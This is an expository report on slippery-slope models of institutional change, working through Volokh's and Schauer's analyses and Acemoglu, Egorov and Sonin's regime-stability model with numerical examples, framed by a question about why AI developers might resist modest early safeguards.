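# Why actors refuse reforms they like: slippery-slope models of institutional change and early AI safeguards

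## What slippery-slope opposition is

Slippery-slope opposition occurs when an actor rejects a reform they would like if no others followed, because of the further changes they expect it to bring. Political economists use the idea to explain why some institutions survive even though everyone involved, including the people in charge, would be better off under slightly different ones.

A ruler governs alone, and investors in his country keep their money abroad because he could seize it at any time. If he set up a council with power over taxes and laws, and gave the investors most of the seats, they would bring the money home, trade would grow, and his income would rise from, say, 10 a year to 14. He would still have the crown and the army, and on those terms he would welcome the council. But once the investors had the votes, they would want the army and the crown lands too, and the new rules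 would let them take both. That would leave him with 3 a year, so he refuses the council and keeps his 10.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case in which a step that someone likes makes it materially more likely that other people will later take a step that this person opposes. *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, an instalment of the same article on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that the first step alone may be the best outcome for society, but society may not get it because some people who favour that step in principle oppose it for fear of the next. Volokh calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency".

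### Terms

In these models, an institution is a rule that fixes both what people receive and who decides the next change. Absolute rule, for example, gives the ruler the taxes and the sole right to change anything. The decisive group is the group whose agreement is enough to change the institution under the current rules. Under absolute rule that is the ruler, and under the council it is the investors, who hold most of the seats. The halfway arrangement is the institution that the first reform creates, between the status quo and the feared end point. In this example, it is a monarchy with a council.

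An arrangement is stable if those who hold power under it will not change it, given what would follow, even if it is nobody's favourite. Suppose the investors knew that without a crown the poor would soon outvote them and tax their fortunes. They would then leave the ruler his army, and the crown with its council would be stable. In the original story that arrangement is unstable, which is why absolute rule is stable.

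The discount factor β is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an actor gives to the next period relative to this one. With a β of 0.9, ten coins next year count as nine today, so a more patient actor has a higher β. The more patient the ruler is, the less willing he is to accept the council. Suppose the council would last one year before the investors took the rest. Accepting it would give him 14 in the first year and 3 every year after, while refusing would give him 10 every year. He would accept only if his β were below 4/11, or about 0.36.

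A commitment problem exists when those who gain power from a reform cannot bind themselves not to use it for further changes. The investors may swear that they want only a council, but nothing forces them to keep their word once they have the seats. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on that year's economics prize, explains why neither a ruler nor reformers can solve the problem with a promise. The ruler could keep all his power and promise better treatment, but he would have reason to break his word afterwards. The reformers could promise to compensate him for stepping aside, but they would have no reason to do so once he had given up his power.

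The ruler assumes that the council would not last. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020), in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, stress that most institutions are in constant flux and that earlier choices can shape how they change later. If this is right, an actor who expects a halfway arrangement to change is making an ordinary guess, though the direction of the change is harder to predict.

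### Four reasons for opposing a small reform

People can oppose a small reform without fearing that it will lead to larger ones. Suppose a town wants a board of inspectors to visit its mills once a year, and a mill owner objects.

He may object because the visit stops his machines for a day and he gets nothing in return. This is direct-cost opposition, in which the reform itself is costly, whatever follows it.

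Or the mill owner might accept the inspectors' visits, and even profit from them because customers trust an inspected mill, but object to the power the reform gives others, since the town would also let the board write next year's rules. His fear could come true without anyone changing their mind, because the inspectors may have wanted stricter rules all along.

He may also not know whether he will gain. Suppose the scheme would make 60 of 100 mills better off by one unit each and the other 40 worse off by one unit each. Forty owners know they will gain. The other 60 know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose a third of a unit. Those 60 owners vote against the scheme, even though it would benefit a majority of all owners.

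Lastly, he may expect that experience of inspection will change opinion in the town. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* describes one way this could happen. People may infer from a law's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Neighbours who have grown used to inspected mills may come to think the town should set working hours too.

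Fear of other people's new power and fear of changed opinion are both forms of slippery-slope opposition, because they are about what comes after the reform. Opposition based on direct cost or uncertainty about who will gain doesn't count as slippery-slope opposition. An observer can tell the four reasons apart by watching what the owner does when the town changes its offer.

| Why the owner objects | The town guarantees, and he believes, that nothing further will follow | The board inspects but gets no say over later rules | The town pays every mill that the visits leave worse off | The town shows reliably which mills will gain |
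|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | Still objects | Still objects | Gives way | Still objects |
| Power given to others | Gives way | Gives way | Still objects | Still objects |
| Uncertainty about who will gain | Still objects | Still objects | Gives way | Gives way if his mill is among them |
| Experience will change opinion | Gives way | Still objects | Still objects | Still objects |

Real opponents often hold several of these reasons at once, and then no single offer will settle the matter. Their speeches are even weaker evidence of their reasons. Volokh notes that people who dislike both the first step and the later one sometimes argue only that the first will lead to the second, because some of their listeners like the first step. An owner who objects to losing a day's work therefore has good reason to talk about tyranny instead.

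### Fallacy or forecast

Logic textbooks usually classify the slippery-slope argument as a fallacy, though Walton (2015) notes in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* that they occasionally concede it is not always one. The label fits some versions better than others. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, separates logical versions from empirical ones. One logical version holds that because no sharp line divides A from B, whoever allows A must allow B. That does not follow, since a speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, yet a limit somewhere near 30 still makes sense. The empirical version is a prediction that B will come after A, and a critic has to ask how probable B is and whether it would be bad.

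The legal scholar Frederick Schauer analyzed slippery-slope arguments in *Slippery Slopes* (1985). *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* (Mayo, 1992) describes his distinction between an "instant case", the tolerable step under discussion, and a "danger case", an intolerable result that may come later. Someone making a slippery-slope argument concedes that the instant case is unobjectionable in itself but claims that it makes the danger case more likely. Someone who opposes censoring *Hamlet* objects to the censorship itself, so they don't need a slippery-slope argument. The two cases must also be distinguishable, at least in words. Otherwise, the objection is only that the proposal is too broad. Schauer's example of an overly broad proposal is a ban on publishing plans for a hydrogen bomb because they endanger the public, a reason that would also justify banning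 much that people should remain free to publish.

Schauer also excluded objections to "added authority" from slippery-slope arguments. A critic may have nothing against six-person juries but still object when a court approves them, because the court thereby assumes the authority to decide how large juries should be. Mayo counts these objections as slippery-slope arguments, because people seldom mind a grant of authority except for the bad decisions they expect from it. Mayo's view seems better for studying institutions, since the ruler objects to the council on these grounds. Mayo also requires intermediate cases between the first step and the last, and a gradual corruption of judgment along the way. These requirements fit the ruler's case less well, because the investors can go from the council to full control in one move, with their judgment intact.

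A slope argument becomes a forecast when it includes a mechanism by which the first step makes the later one more likely. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, list this as one of the three components of any slope argument, along with an acceptable first decision and an unacceptable later one. The blog The Incidental Economist quotes the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman on a case with no mechanism. The federal taxing power would in theory let the American government tax incomes at 100 percent, but there is no slope because the government has no incentive to do so. The blog also quotes Schauer, who thought many slope claims were "widely exaggerated" and wanted those who make them to supply the evidence.

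Volokh divides the decision into three questions: how much one likes A, how much one dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead others to B. Write *g* for the gain from A and *L* for the loss from B. Opposing A then makes sense if

*L* × [P(B if A passes) − P(B if A fails)] > *g*.

If a reform brings a gain of 4 and B would bring a loss of 20, then raising the chance of B from 10 to 25 percent adds an expected loss of 3, and the reform is worth having. Raising the chance to 40 percent adds an expected loss of 6, and the reform is not worth having. Arguments about long slopes also need more evidence than arguments about short ones, because five steps that are each 90 percent likely once the one before has happened have only a 59 percent chance of all happening.

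People who argue from slippery slopes often forget to subtract the chance that B would happen without A. The Incidental Economist bases an objection on this, using the claim that a mandate to buy health insurance would lead to a mandate to buy broccoli. The blog argues that if Congress ever passed the broccoli mandate, the cause would be some motive behind both laws, not the first law itself. B would then be equally likely with or without A, and the left side of the inequality would be zero. The objection is strong where the same people decide both steps for the same reasons, but much weaker where A changes who decides. The investors wanted the army before there was a council, but only the council gives them the votes to take it. Volokh adds that refusing A may itself bring about B, if voters turn against opponents who seem obstinate. The difference may then be negative, and the danger of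 B becomes a reason to accept A.

Rizzo and Whitman also report three objections from the theory of rational choice. First, if the later step is bad, people can refuse it when it comes. Second, if the whole sequence is bad, its beginning should not look attractive. Third, if people will want the last step by the time they take it, today's view of it should not count for more. Rizzo and Whitman answer mainly by studying how one accepted argument prepares the way for another. The objections are easier to answer in the ruler's case. He cannot refuse the later step, because the decision will belong to the investors. He already counts the end of the sequence against its beginning, which is why he turns the council down. Nobody's view changes along the way, since the investors already want the last step and he will dislike it just as much when it comes.

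Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, is more sceptical, arguing that people who are poor at keeping to distinctions will also be poor at telling good slope arguments from bad ones, and so had better not use them. Asking for a mechanism partly answers this objection, because outsiders can check who would gain power and what those people want. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) objects to the name instead, and treats the empirical version as a plain argument from bad consequences. Walton distinguishes the two, arguing that a true slope involves a loss of control somewhere along the way. The label matters little in the ruler's case, because he loses control at a definite point, the day the council first sits.

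Belief in a slippery slope also affects the evidence for it. Rizzo and Whitman distinguish the slope argument from the slope event, the actual slide from one decision to the next, and observe that a persuasive argument may prevent the event. When actors believe the argument, they block the reform, and nobody learns whether the later steps would have followed. A list of reforms that did lead to later steps therefore omits the reforms that were refused, and a refusal is evidence that someone feared those steps but not that the fear was justified.

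### Two questions about AI safeguards

A modest safeguard is an early, low-cost duty on AI developers, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. A company that could easily accept such a duty may still fear what legislators or regulators will ask for next. Do the models predict that this fear will make companies resist modest safeguards more than the cost of the duties alone would? If so, can the order or design of the reforms weaken that resistance?

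## The basic model: a ruler, a middle class and three regimes

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) models the ruler's problem as a game between an elite, which holds power at the start, and a middle class, which has money to invest. The country can have one of three regimes. Under absolute monarchy (*a*), the elite rules without checks and the middle class has no political rights. Under constitutional monarchy (*c*), the middle class is secure enough to invest, which raises the elite's tax revenue. Under democracy (*d*), the middle class has even more influence and the elite loses its privileges.

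The elite likes constitutional monarchy best and democracy least. The middle class likes democracy best and absolute monarchy least. Under absolute monarchy the elite alone decides whether the regime changes, and under the other two regimes the middle class does. The model needs only these rankings, but numbers make it easier to follow.

| Regime | Who decides on the next change | Elite's payoff per period | Middle class's payoff per period |
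|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy (*a*) | Elite | 5 | 1 |
| Constitutional monarchy (*c*) | Middle class | 7 | 4 |
| Democracy (*d*) | Middle class | 2 | 6 |

### When the elite refuses

We can solve the game by starting at the end. In a democracy the middle class decides, and it already has its favourite regime, so democracy stays. Under constitutional monarchy the middle class also decides, and it prefers 6 a period to 4, so it moves to democracy after one period. The elite can foresee this, so it has to choose between absolute monarchy for ever and one period of constitutional monarchy followed by democracy for ever.

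Write *w*(a), *w*(c) and *w*(d) for the elite's payoffs. A payoff of *w* in every period from now on is worth *w* + β*w* + β²*w* + …, which adds up to *w*/(1 − β). The two options are then worth

refusing: *w*(a) / (1 − β)

reforming: *w*(c) + β*w*(d) / (1 − β).

Multiplying both by (1 − β) shows that refusing is better when *w*(a) > (1 − β)*w*(c) + β*w*(d). Solving for β gives the threshold:

β > [*w*(c) − *w*(a)] / [*w*(c) − *w*(d)].

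The numerator is what the elite gains while the halfway arrangement lasts, and the denominator is how far it drops from that level afterwards. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (7 − 5)/(7 − 2), or 0.4. The same formula gives 4/11 for the ruler who stood to go from 10 a year to 14 and then to 3.

| β | Value of refusing | Value of reforming | The elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 7.5 | Reforms |
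| 0.4 | 8.33 | 8.33 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | Refuses |
| 0.9 | 50 | 25 | Refuses |

As long as democracy is worse for the elite than absolute monarchy, the fall from *c* to *d* is larger than the gain from *a* to *c*. The fraction is therefore below 1, and a patient enough elite refuses the reform whatever the exact payoffs are. Raising the elite's payoff under constitutional monarchy has a limited effect. At 20 instead of 7, the threshold would rise only to 15/18, or about 0.83, because the higher payoff lasts one period while democracy lasts for all the later ones. Raising the payoff under democracy is more effective. An increase from 2 to 4 lifts the threshold to 2/3, and at 5 the elite loses nothing from democracy and accepts the reform at any level of patience.

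Both groups would be better off if constitutional monarchy lasted, with the elite getting 7 a period instead of 5 and the middle class 4 instead of 1. Absolute monarchy is therefore Pareto inefficient, meaning that another arrangement would make everyone better off. The middle class loses more from the elite's refusal to reform than the elite does, but because of the commitment problem it cannot credibly promise to stop at constitutional monarchy.

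Here patience prevents a reform that both sides want, although it usually helps people cooperate. In the working-paper version of the article, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) observe that only democracy is stable when β is small, but absolute monarchy is also stable when β is large. They contrast this with a related model by Gomes and Jehiel, in which players can pay one another and outcomes may be inefficient when β is small.

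The working paper also lists other situations with the same structure. Two countries at war may both gain from a concession, but the one that would make it refuses because it would shift the balance of power for the next round. A company's board may reject a chief executive who would raise the firm's value, because the directors expect the new executive to become powerful and cut their privileges. Earlier economists described similar cases of dictators and oligarchs who would not pay for schools or public works because they feared losing power.

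### Finding the stable regimes

The general version allows any finite number of people and regimes. Acemoglu and colleagues call the decisive groups "winning coalitions" and put two conditions on them. First, if a group can change the regime, it can still do so after more people join it. Second, any two groups that can change the same regime must share at least one member, so that separate groups cannot order opposite changes at once. Dictatorship, majority rule and supermajority rule meet both conditions. A rule under which either person 1 alone or persons 2 and 3 together could change the regime fails the second.

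They then ask where a society of patient people would end up from each starting regime, and require the answer to satisfy three axioms. Desirability means that society moves from one regime to another only if a decisive group under the old regime receives more under the new one. Stability means that society moves only to a regime that will last. Rationality means that society does not settle on a regime, old or new, if a decisive group under the old regime could have a lasting one that it prefers to both.

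These axioms settle the example without any discounting. Democracy lasts because the group that decides there has nothing better to move to. Constitutional monarchy can't last. The middle class decides there and prefers democracy, and since democracy lasts, the rationality axiom rules out staying. From absolute monarchy, the stability axiom rules out a move to constitutional monarchy and the desirability axiom rules out a move to democracy, so absolute monarchy stays in place.

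For longer lists of regimes there is a procedure that does this work step by step:

1. Put the regimes in an order such that no decisive group under any regime prefers one that comes later in the order.
2. Mark the first regime as stable.
3. Take the next regime and compare it only with those already marked as stable. If its decisive group prefers none of them, mark it as stable too. Otherwise it is unstable, and society moves from it to the stable regime that its decisive group likes best.
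4. Repeat until no regimes are left.

Acemoglu (2026) applies the procedure to the same three regimes in *Introduction to Dynamic Voting and Constitutions*, his lecture slides for an MIT course. He starts with democracy, then considers constitutional monarchy, which leads to democracy, and finally absolute monarchy, which stays as it is.

Absolute monarchy survives here, as absolute rule did in the ruler's story, because the regime that those in power would prefer is unstable. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude more generally that an arrangement is stable because the alternatives that powerful groups prefer are unstable. Explaining why an institution has lasted therefore requires studying what would have happened after a change, and looking for satisfied rulers can mislead. Democracy is stable because no decisive group there wants another regime, even for one period. Acemoglu calls such a regime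 myopically stable and shows that it is always efficient. A regime that is stable only because people look ahead, as absolute monarchy is here, may be inefficient.

Theorem 1 in the article shows that the procedure works whenever preferences are acyclic. This condition rules out two kinds of cycle. The first runs through several regimes. Suppose the rulers under *x* want only *y*, the rulers under *y* want only *z*, and the rulers under *z* want only *x*. If *x* were stable, the rulers under *z* would move to it, so *z* would be unstable. The rulers under *y* would then have no stable regime to move to, so *y* would be stable. But then the rulers under *x* would move to *y*, and *x* would be unstable. Assuming that *x* is unstable also leads to a contradiction. The second kind arises within a single regime when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to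 A.

Without such circles, at least one answer satisfies the axioms, and all answers that do agree on which regimes are stable. They can differ only on which stable regime society reaches from an unstable one, and they agree on that too if decisive groups can always choose between two attractive alternatives. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, given some mild conditions on who holds power, there are no circles when the regimes lie on a line and people's preferences cross only once along it. This means that whenever one person gains from a move in one direction, everyone further along the line gains too. The example fits this description because the elite and the middle class both gain from the move to constitutional monarchy, and only the middle class gains from the move to democracy.

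The axioms describe where society ends up but not how individuals get it there. Theorem 2 models that process as a game. In every period, proposals for a new regime come from individuals or a fixed agenda, everyone votes in turn, and a proposal passes if its supporters form a decisive group. The players' strategies depend only on the current regime, so nobody can reward or punish others for what they did under an earlier one. If the players are patient enough, every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes leads to one of the regimes that the axioms allow. The order of proposals and votes matters little, which makes the model easier to apply to historical cases, where that order is usually unknown.

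The theorem also needs a cost of changing regimes. In Acemoglu's slides, everyone receives nothing in a period when the regime changes. This cost discourages endless movement between regimes and guarantees an equilibrium in which nobody has to randomize. A whole period's income is a small loss only to patient people. The threshold of 0.4 above leaves this cost out. If the example included it, the elite would earn nothing in the period of reform and nothing again when the middle class moved on to democracy, so they would have no reason to reform.

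In this game, society jumps to its final regime at the start and stays there, without passing through the halfway arrangement. Patient players judge a path by where it ends, so what they would earn along the way hardly matters. The next section covers chance events, outside threats and delays between steps, which can change the results considerably.

### A slope with one more step

The example below is invented and does not come from Acemoglu and colleagues. It has four regimes, and under each of the first three, the decisive group likes the next step but not the one after it. The investors would like a parliament because it would abolish the king's trade monopolies. The townsmen would like votes for all because the labourers would help them tax the great fortunes.

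| Regime | Who decides on the next change | King's payoff | Investors' payoff | Townsmen's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | King | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Council of investors | Investors | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Parliament of property owners | Townsmen | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Votes for all | All adults | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Suppose first that votes for all is impossible, so the parliament is the last possible step, as in the three-regime example. The townsmen keep the parliament, so it is stable. The investors would leave the council for the parliament, so the council is unstable. The king refuses the council because it would lead to the parliament, which he likes less than absolute rule.

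Now suppose that votes for all is possible, and that it is stable because most adults would keep it once they had it. The townsmen prefer it to the parliament, so the parliament is unstable. The investors under the council would like a parliament, but they can see that it would soon give way to votes for all, which would leave them with 2 instead of 5. They therefore keep the council, which makes it stable. The king can now have a council that will last, and he accepts it because 7 is better than 5.

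Adding a fourth regime reverses the prediction. The king's payoffs from the council and the parliament are unchanged, and votes for all would be his worst outcome, yet he accepts the reform only when that outcome is possible. This is because the investors' fear of the townsmen keeps them from moving from the council to the parliament. If a fifth regime followed the same pattern, votes for all would be unstable and the parliament would be stable, so the investors would move to the parliament and the king would again refuse the reform. In such a chain, the last regime is stable, and so is every second regime counting back from it.

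The king also has to believe that the investors are patient. They face the same trade-off as the elite did: their payoff rises by 2 for one period and then falls by 5, so they leave the council alone only if their β is above 0.4. A patient king who thinks the investors are impatient will refuse them the council even in the version with four regimes.

Refusals are harder to predict than the three-regime example suggests, because an observer needs to know where the slope ends and who would hold power at each point along it. A mistake about the last step can reverse the forecast for the first. A more distant danger can also make a nearby reform safer.

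Acemoglu describes a similar pattern in elite clubs. Everyone wants to belong, but members want the club to be as small as possible, and a strict majority can expel the rest, starting with the most junior. A club of two is stable because one vote out of two is not a majority and the junior member won't vote to leave. A club of three is unstable because the two senior members can expel the third, knowing that a club of two is stable. In a club of four, the two most senior members need the third member's vote to expel the fourth. The third would prefer a club of three, but he refuses because he would be expelled next. His slippery-slope opposition protects the fourth member and makes the club stable. The stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a club of any other size shrinks to the nearest stable size below it.

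A small change in the rules can reverse these answers too. Acemoglu offers another example as a model of purges in the Soviet Politburo. Members have different amounts of power, each prefers a group in which their own share is larger, and any part of the group with more than half of its power can eliminate the rest. Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join in. A group of three is therefore stable here and a group of two is not, the opposite of the result for clubs with equal votes.

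Acemoglu and colleagues also apply their framework to political rights and extremists. In an invented example, a country's voters are 20 percent far left, 14 percent moderate left, 25 percent centre and 41 percent right. The far left is violent enough that the centre and the right would both like to take away its vote, and together they have 66 percent of the votes, enough to do so. But the right would then hold 41 of every 80 remaining votes, a majority that would let it set policy without the centre and disenfranchise the moderate left as well. The centre may therefore defend the voting rights of people it detests, for the same reason that the elite keeps absolute monarchy.

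### When payoffs and power come apart

The elite would have no dilemma if it could get the income of a constitutional monarchy while keeping the sole right to decide on further changes. Theorem 3 in the 2012 article generalizes this point by showing that no inefficient regime can be stable if the payoffs of any regime are also available under the decision rules of any other.

Suppose that a regime *x* is stable although everyone would be better off under *y*. By assumption, there is also a regime *z* that gives everyone the same payoffs as *y* but keeps the same people in power as *x*. If *z* is stable, the rulers of *x* will move to it. If *z* is unstable, those same rulers prefer some other stable regime to *z*, and they could have moved there directly from *x*. Both cases contradict the assumption that *x* is stable.

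In the story of the elite, the assumption fails because the middle class invests only when it has the power to protect its property, so the elite can't collect the extra revenue without giving up power. The inefficiency depends on this link between revenue and power. If a reform's benefits come from the rule itself, and the transfer of power is only a feature of how someone drafted it, those in power can adopt the rule without the transfer. The theorem then gives no reason to expect that the reform will fail for long. Fears of a slippery slope should therefore obstruct reforms most when the benefits depend on the transfer of power.

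The theorem makes the strong assumption that every combination of payoffs and power is available. In practice, only some will be. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the framework can include limited compensation by adding regimes that have the same decision rules but divide income differently. A rule requiring the elite's consent to any further change would instead avoid the problem by limiting how far power could shift.

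### Precursors

Acemoglu and colleagues name two earlier papers as the most important precursors of their own, both about clubs whose members vote on who else may join. Kevin Roberts wrote one of them in 1999, and a lightly amended version appeared as *Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015). He ranks all potential members by seniority, so a club of ten consists of the ten most senior people. The members decide by majority vote how large the club will be in the next period. Every change in size changes the electorate, and the new electorate may want a different size again.

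Voting on a sequence of future clubs could easily produce cycles, but Roberts proves that it does not if junior members are always keener on a large club than senior ones. The median member's choice then prevails in each period, even though each vote can change who that member is. The club grows or shrinks steadily until it settles at one size.

Roberts distinguishes two kinds of steady state. A club is in an extrinsic steady state when its median member is content with its present size, and in an intrinsic one when the median member would like a different size but fears what the next electorate would do. In one of his examples, applied here to a club of thirteen, the median member would like the club to have twelve members. But the median member of a club of twelve would prefer ten, and a club of ten would last. Each member's loss is the square of the distance between the club's size and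 his ideal. If the club stays at thirteen, the present median member loses 1 in every period. If he cuts it to twelve, he loses nothing for one period and 4 in every later one. He therefore leaves the club at thirteen if his discount factor is at least 1/4. The formula for the elite gives the same threshold, since he would gain 1 for one period and then fall by 4.

This is the elite's refusal in a setting without monarchs or revolutions, and it can explain why an organization stops growing when growth would benefit its members. Roberts shows that in clubs that share the cost of a public good, the median member always wants more people to join, because each newcomer pays part of the bill. If such a club stops short of admitting everyone, it is because the current median member fears how the enlarged club would vote. He suggests the European Union as an example. He also finds that these stopping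 points are fragile. If an unexpected shock removes the reason for stopping, membership moves in the direction the median member wanted all along, whatever the shock was.

The other precursor is *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 2001), which models a society whose founders admit new members over a fixed number of rounds. A single vote is enough to let someone in, and nobody ever leaves. In the simplest version, each person regards every other as a friend or an enemy and wants to spend as many rounds as possible with friends and as few as possible with enemies. A founder may still keep a friend out, because the friend could later vote in the founder's enemies.

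Barberà and colleagues also find cases in which this fear disappears. In the last round, newcomers have no time left to vote, so everyone can safely admit their friends. And if friends of friends are always friends, founders can admit their friends in the first round, because nobody they let in will add anyone they dislike. People therefore oppose a reform on slippery-slope grounds only if those who gain power have different preferences from those who give it to them, and enough time to act on those preferences.

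One example, which runs for four rounds, has a long chain like the one with four regimes. A founder has five friends and regards everyone else as an enemy. Each friend has one friend of his own. These five friends of friends all like D, and D likes only E. If the founder admits his friends at once, they will admit theirs in the second round. This carries little risk for them, because the newcomers will not admit D before the last round for fear that D would then admit E.

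The founder does better by admitting E himself in the first round, along with his friends. Once E is inside, the people further down the chain have nothing more to fear from D and would admit D as soon as they could. The founder's friends don't want D, so they now keep their own friends out until the last round. If each round with a friend counts as 1 and each round with an enemy as slightly worse than −1, the founder gets about 11 points instead of about 4. He votes for an enemy even though he could have admitted his friends with his own vote alone. As in the chain of regimes, a change at the far end of the slope reverses the decisions near the start.

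These two papers are about membership, whereas Lagunoff (2009), in *Dynamic stability and reform of political institutions*, studies changes to the decision rules themselves. Today's rule determines tomorrow's, and he treats the rules as if they were players that can hand future authority to one another. A rule is stable if people deciding under it keep it, and a reform occurs when they choose a different one.

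In this model, a rule's stability depends on whether its choices are consistent over time, meaning that a decision that looks right under the rule today will still look right tomorrow. Lagunoff finds that simple majority rule is consistent in many common settings where wealth-weighted voting is not. One plausible reason is that ordinary economic policy changes who is rich. Under wealth-weighted voting, a tax decision can therefore shift power without a constitutional change, which gives those in power a reason to change the rule before it starts to work against them. His result also covers protests, threats and private investment, which let people without a vote influence what happens next.

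## When the models predict that a reform will pass

In the basic model, a patient elite refuses constitutional monarchy because democracy is certain to follow a year later, while absolute monarchy is safe for as long as the elite wants to keep it. Real elites are rarely so sure of either. Democracy may take many years to arrive, or never arrive, and refusing a reform can itself be dangerous.

### Delay, chance and danger

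The calculations below are original to this report and change one assumption at a time. As before, the elite gets 5 a year under absolute monarchy, 7 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy. With an annual β of 0.9, permanent absolute monarchy is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to the elite, and permanent democracy is worth 20.

Suppose that something guarantees constitutional monarchy for *T* years before democracy can arrive. The elite then gets 7 for *T* years and 2 in every later year, which is worth

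7 × (1 − β^*T*)/(1 − β) + 2 × β^*T*/(1 − β) = 70 − 50β^*T*.

This is more than 50 when β^*T* is below 0.4. The basic model's threshold of 0.4 still applies, but to the weight on everything after the delay. *T* must therefore exceed ln 0.4 / ln 0.9, or about 8.7 years. The elite refuses the reform with an eight-year guarantee, which makes it worth 48.5, but accepts it with a nine-year guarantee, which makes it worth 50.6.

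Now suppose there is no guarantee, but democracy follows only with probability *q* in each year. Write *V* for the value of living under constitutional monarchy. The elite gets 7 this year, and next year it either still has *V* or has dropped to 20:

*V* = 7 + 0.9 × [(1 − *q*)*V* + 20*q*], so *V* = (7 + 18*q*)/(0.1 + 0.9*q*).

This is more than 50 when 7 + 18*q* > 5 + 45*q*, or when *q* is below 2/27 (about 0.074). At that probability constitutional monarchy would last 13.5 years on average, compared with the 8.7 years needed when the date is certain. The difference comes from discounting, because the elite loses more if the slide comes some years early than it gains if the slide comes the same number of years late. If *q* is 1/9, constitutional monarchy lasts nine years on average but is worth only 45, so the elite refuses it, though it would have accepted if constitutional monarchy were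 guaranteed to last nine years.

Finally, suppose that refusing is dangerous too, because absolute monarchy collapses into democracy with probability 0.1 a year. Write *R* for the value of refusing:

*R* = 5 + 0.9 × (0.9*R* + 0.1 × 20), so *R* = 6.8/0.19, or about 35.8.

The elite now compares *V* with 35.8 instead of 50. Cross-multiplying (7 + 18*q*)/(0.1 + 0.9*q*) > 6.8/0.19 gives 0.65 > 2.7*q*, so the elite accepts if *q* is below about 0.24. It will accept even a reform that would last only about four years on average. It has no reason to wait, since it will face the same choice next year if the monarchy survives.

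If *p* is the annual probability that refusal brings democracy, the general condition for accepting is

*q* < *p* × [*w*(c) − *w*(d)]/[*w*(a) − *w*(d)] + [(1 − β)/β] × [*w*(c) − *w*(a)]/[*w*(a) − *w*(d)].

With these payoffs, the formula multiplies *p* by 5/3, and the rest of the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as β approaches 1. An extremely patient elite therefore tolerates almost no risk of a slide if refusing is safe. If refusing is dangerous, even the most patient elite accepts the reform whenever *q* is less than 5/3 times *p*.

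| Assumption | The elite's choice at β = 0.9 | The elite's choice at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy follows after one year | Refuses | Refuses |
| Democracy follows after a guaranteed delay | Accepts if the delay is at least 8.7 years | Accepts if the delay is at least 91 years |
| Democracy follows with probability *q* a year | Accepts if *q* is below 0.074 | Accepts if *q* is below 0.0067 |
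| The same, but refusing brings democracy with probability 0.1 a year | Accepts if *q* is below 0.24 | Accepts if *q* is below 0.17 |

Patience therefore leads to refusal only when the status quo is safe. Two equally patient elites can make opposite choices if they disagree about how long they could hold out.

### The threat of revolution

Refusing a reform may expose the elite to something worse than democracy, such as a revolution that leaves it with nothing. If the annual risk of revolution is *p*, refusing is worth 5/(0.1 + 0.9*p*) to the elite. The reform is worth 25 even when democracy is certain to follow a year later. Refusing is worth less than that once *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent, so above that level of risk the elite accepts the reform even though it knows democracy will follow.

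This kind of threat is the basis of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of how countries became democratic. In his lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) starts by distinguishing formal power, which the rules grant, from actual power, which comes from money, force or numbers. When an elite rules, the poor have no formal power, but they sometimes have the actual power to overthrow the government. That power is temporary because they can organize only occasionally.

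In an invented example of the model, national income is 100 a year, and the poor majority gets 40. If the poor could set taxes, they would raise their share to 60. A revolution would permanently reduce income by 45 a year and leave them the remaining 55. On average, they can organize one in only one year out of ten, and an attempt in any other year would destroy everything.

In a threatening year the poor would rather revolt than go on with 40. The elite could offer them 60, but the poor know that it will stop paying once the danger has passed and pay again only at the next threat. With later years discounted at a β of 0.9, the years at 60 would carry 19 percent of the total weight, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The poor would then average 40 + 0.19 × 20, or 43.8, which is less than the 55 they get from revolting, so they would still revolt. The vote would give them 60 every year, whether or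 not they could still threaten anyone. The elite therefore extends the franchise, which turns the temporary actual power of the poor into lasting formal power.

The vote works as a concession only if it lasts and leaves the poor better off than revolution would. Acemoglu assumes that it lasts, by making democracy irreversible in this version of the model, and states the other requirement as an explicit condition. If revolution left the poor 70 instead of 55, even democracy would not stop them from revolting. If it left them only 42, temporary transfers would be enough and the elite would keep its monopoly on power. At some values in between, the outcome is partly random. If revolution left them 50, for example, they might accept transfers now in the hope of getting the vote at the next threat, so the elite sometimes risks withholding it.

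The elite's promise of transfers is a little more credible if the poor can punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. The elite can then credibly promise larger transfers for quiet years, but still only up to a limit.

The elite can also use repression, and does so if repression is cheap enough or if even giving the poor the vote would not prevent a revolution. Greater inequality makes repression more attractive, because poor voters would choose higher taxes in a more unequal country. If inequality is low, the poor have too little to gain from a revolution to threaten one. In the model, democracy therefore emerges at intermediate levels of inequality.

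In this theory, the poor want a guarantee that nobody will reverse the reform, whereas the elite in the basic model wants a guarantee that it will go no further. When both worries are present, a partial reform can settle the conflict only if neither side can change it later. A reform that the elite could easily cancel would reassure the elite but would not stop a revolution.

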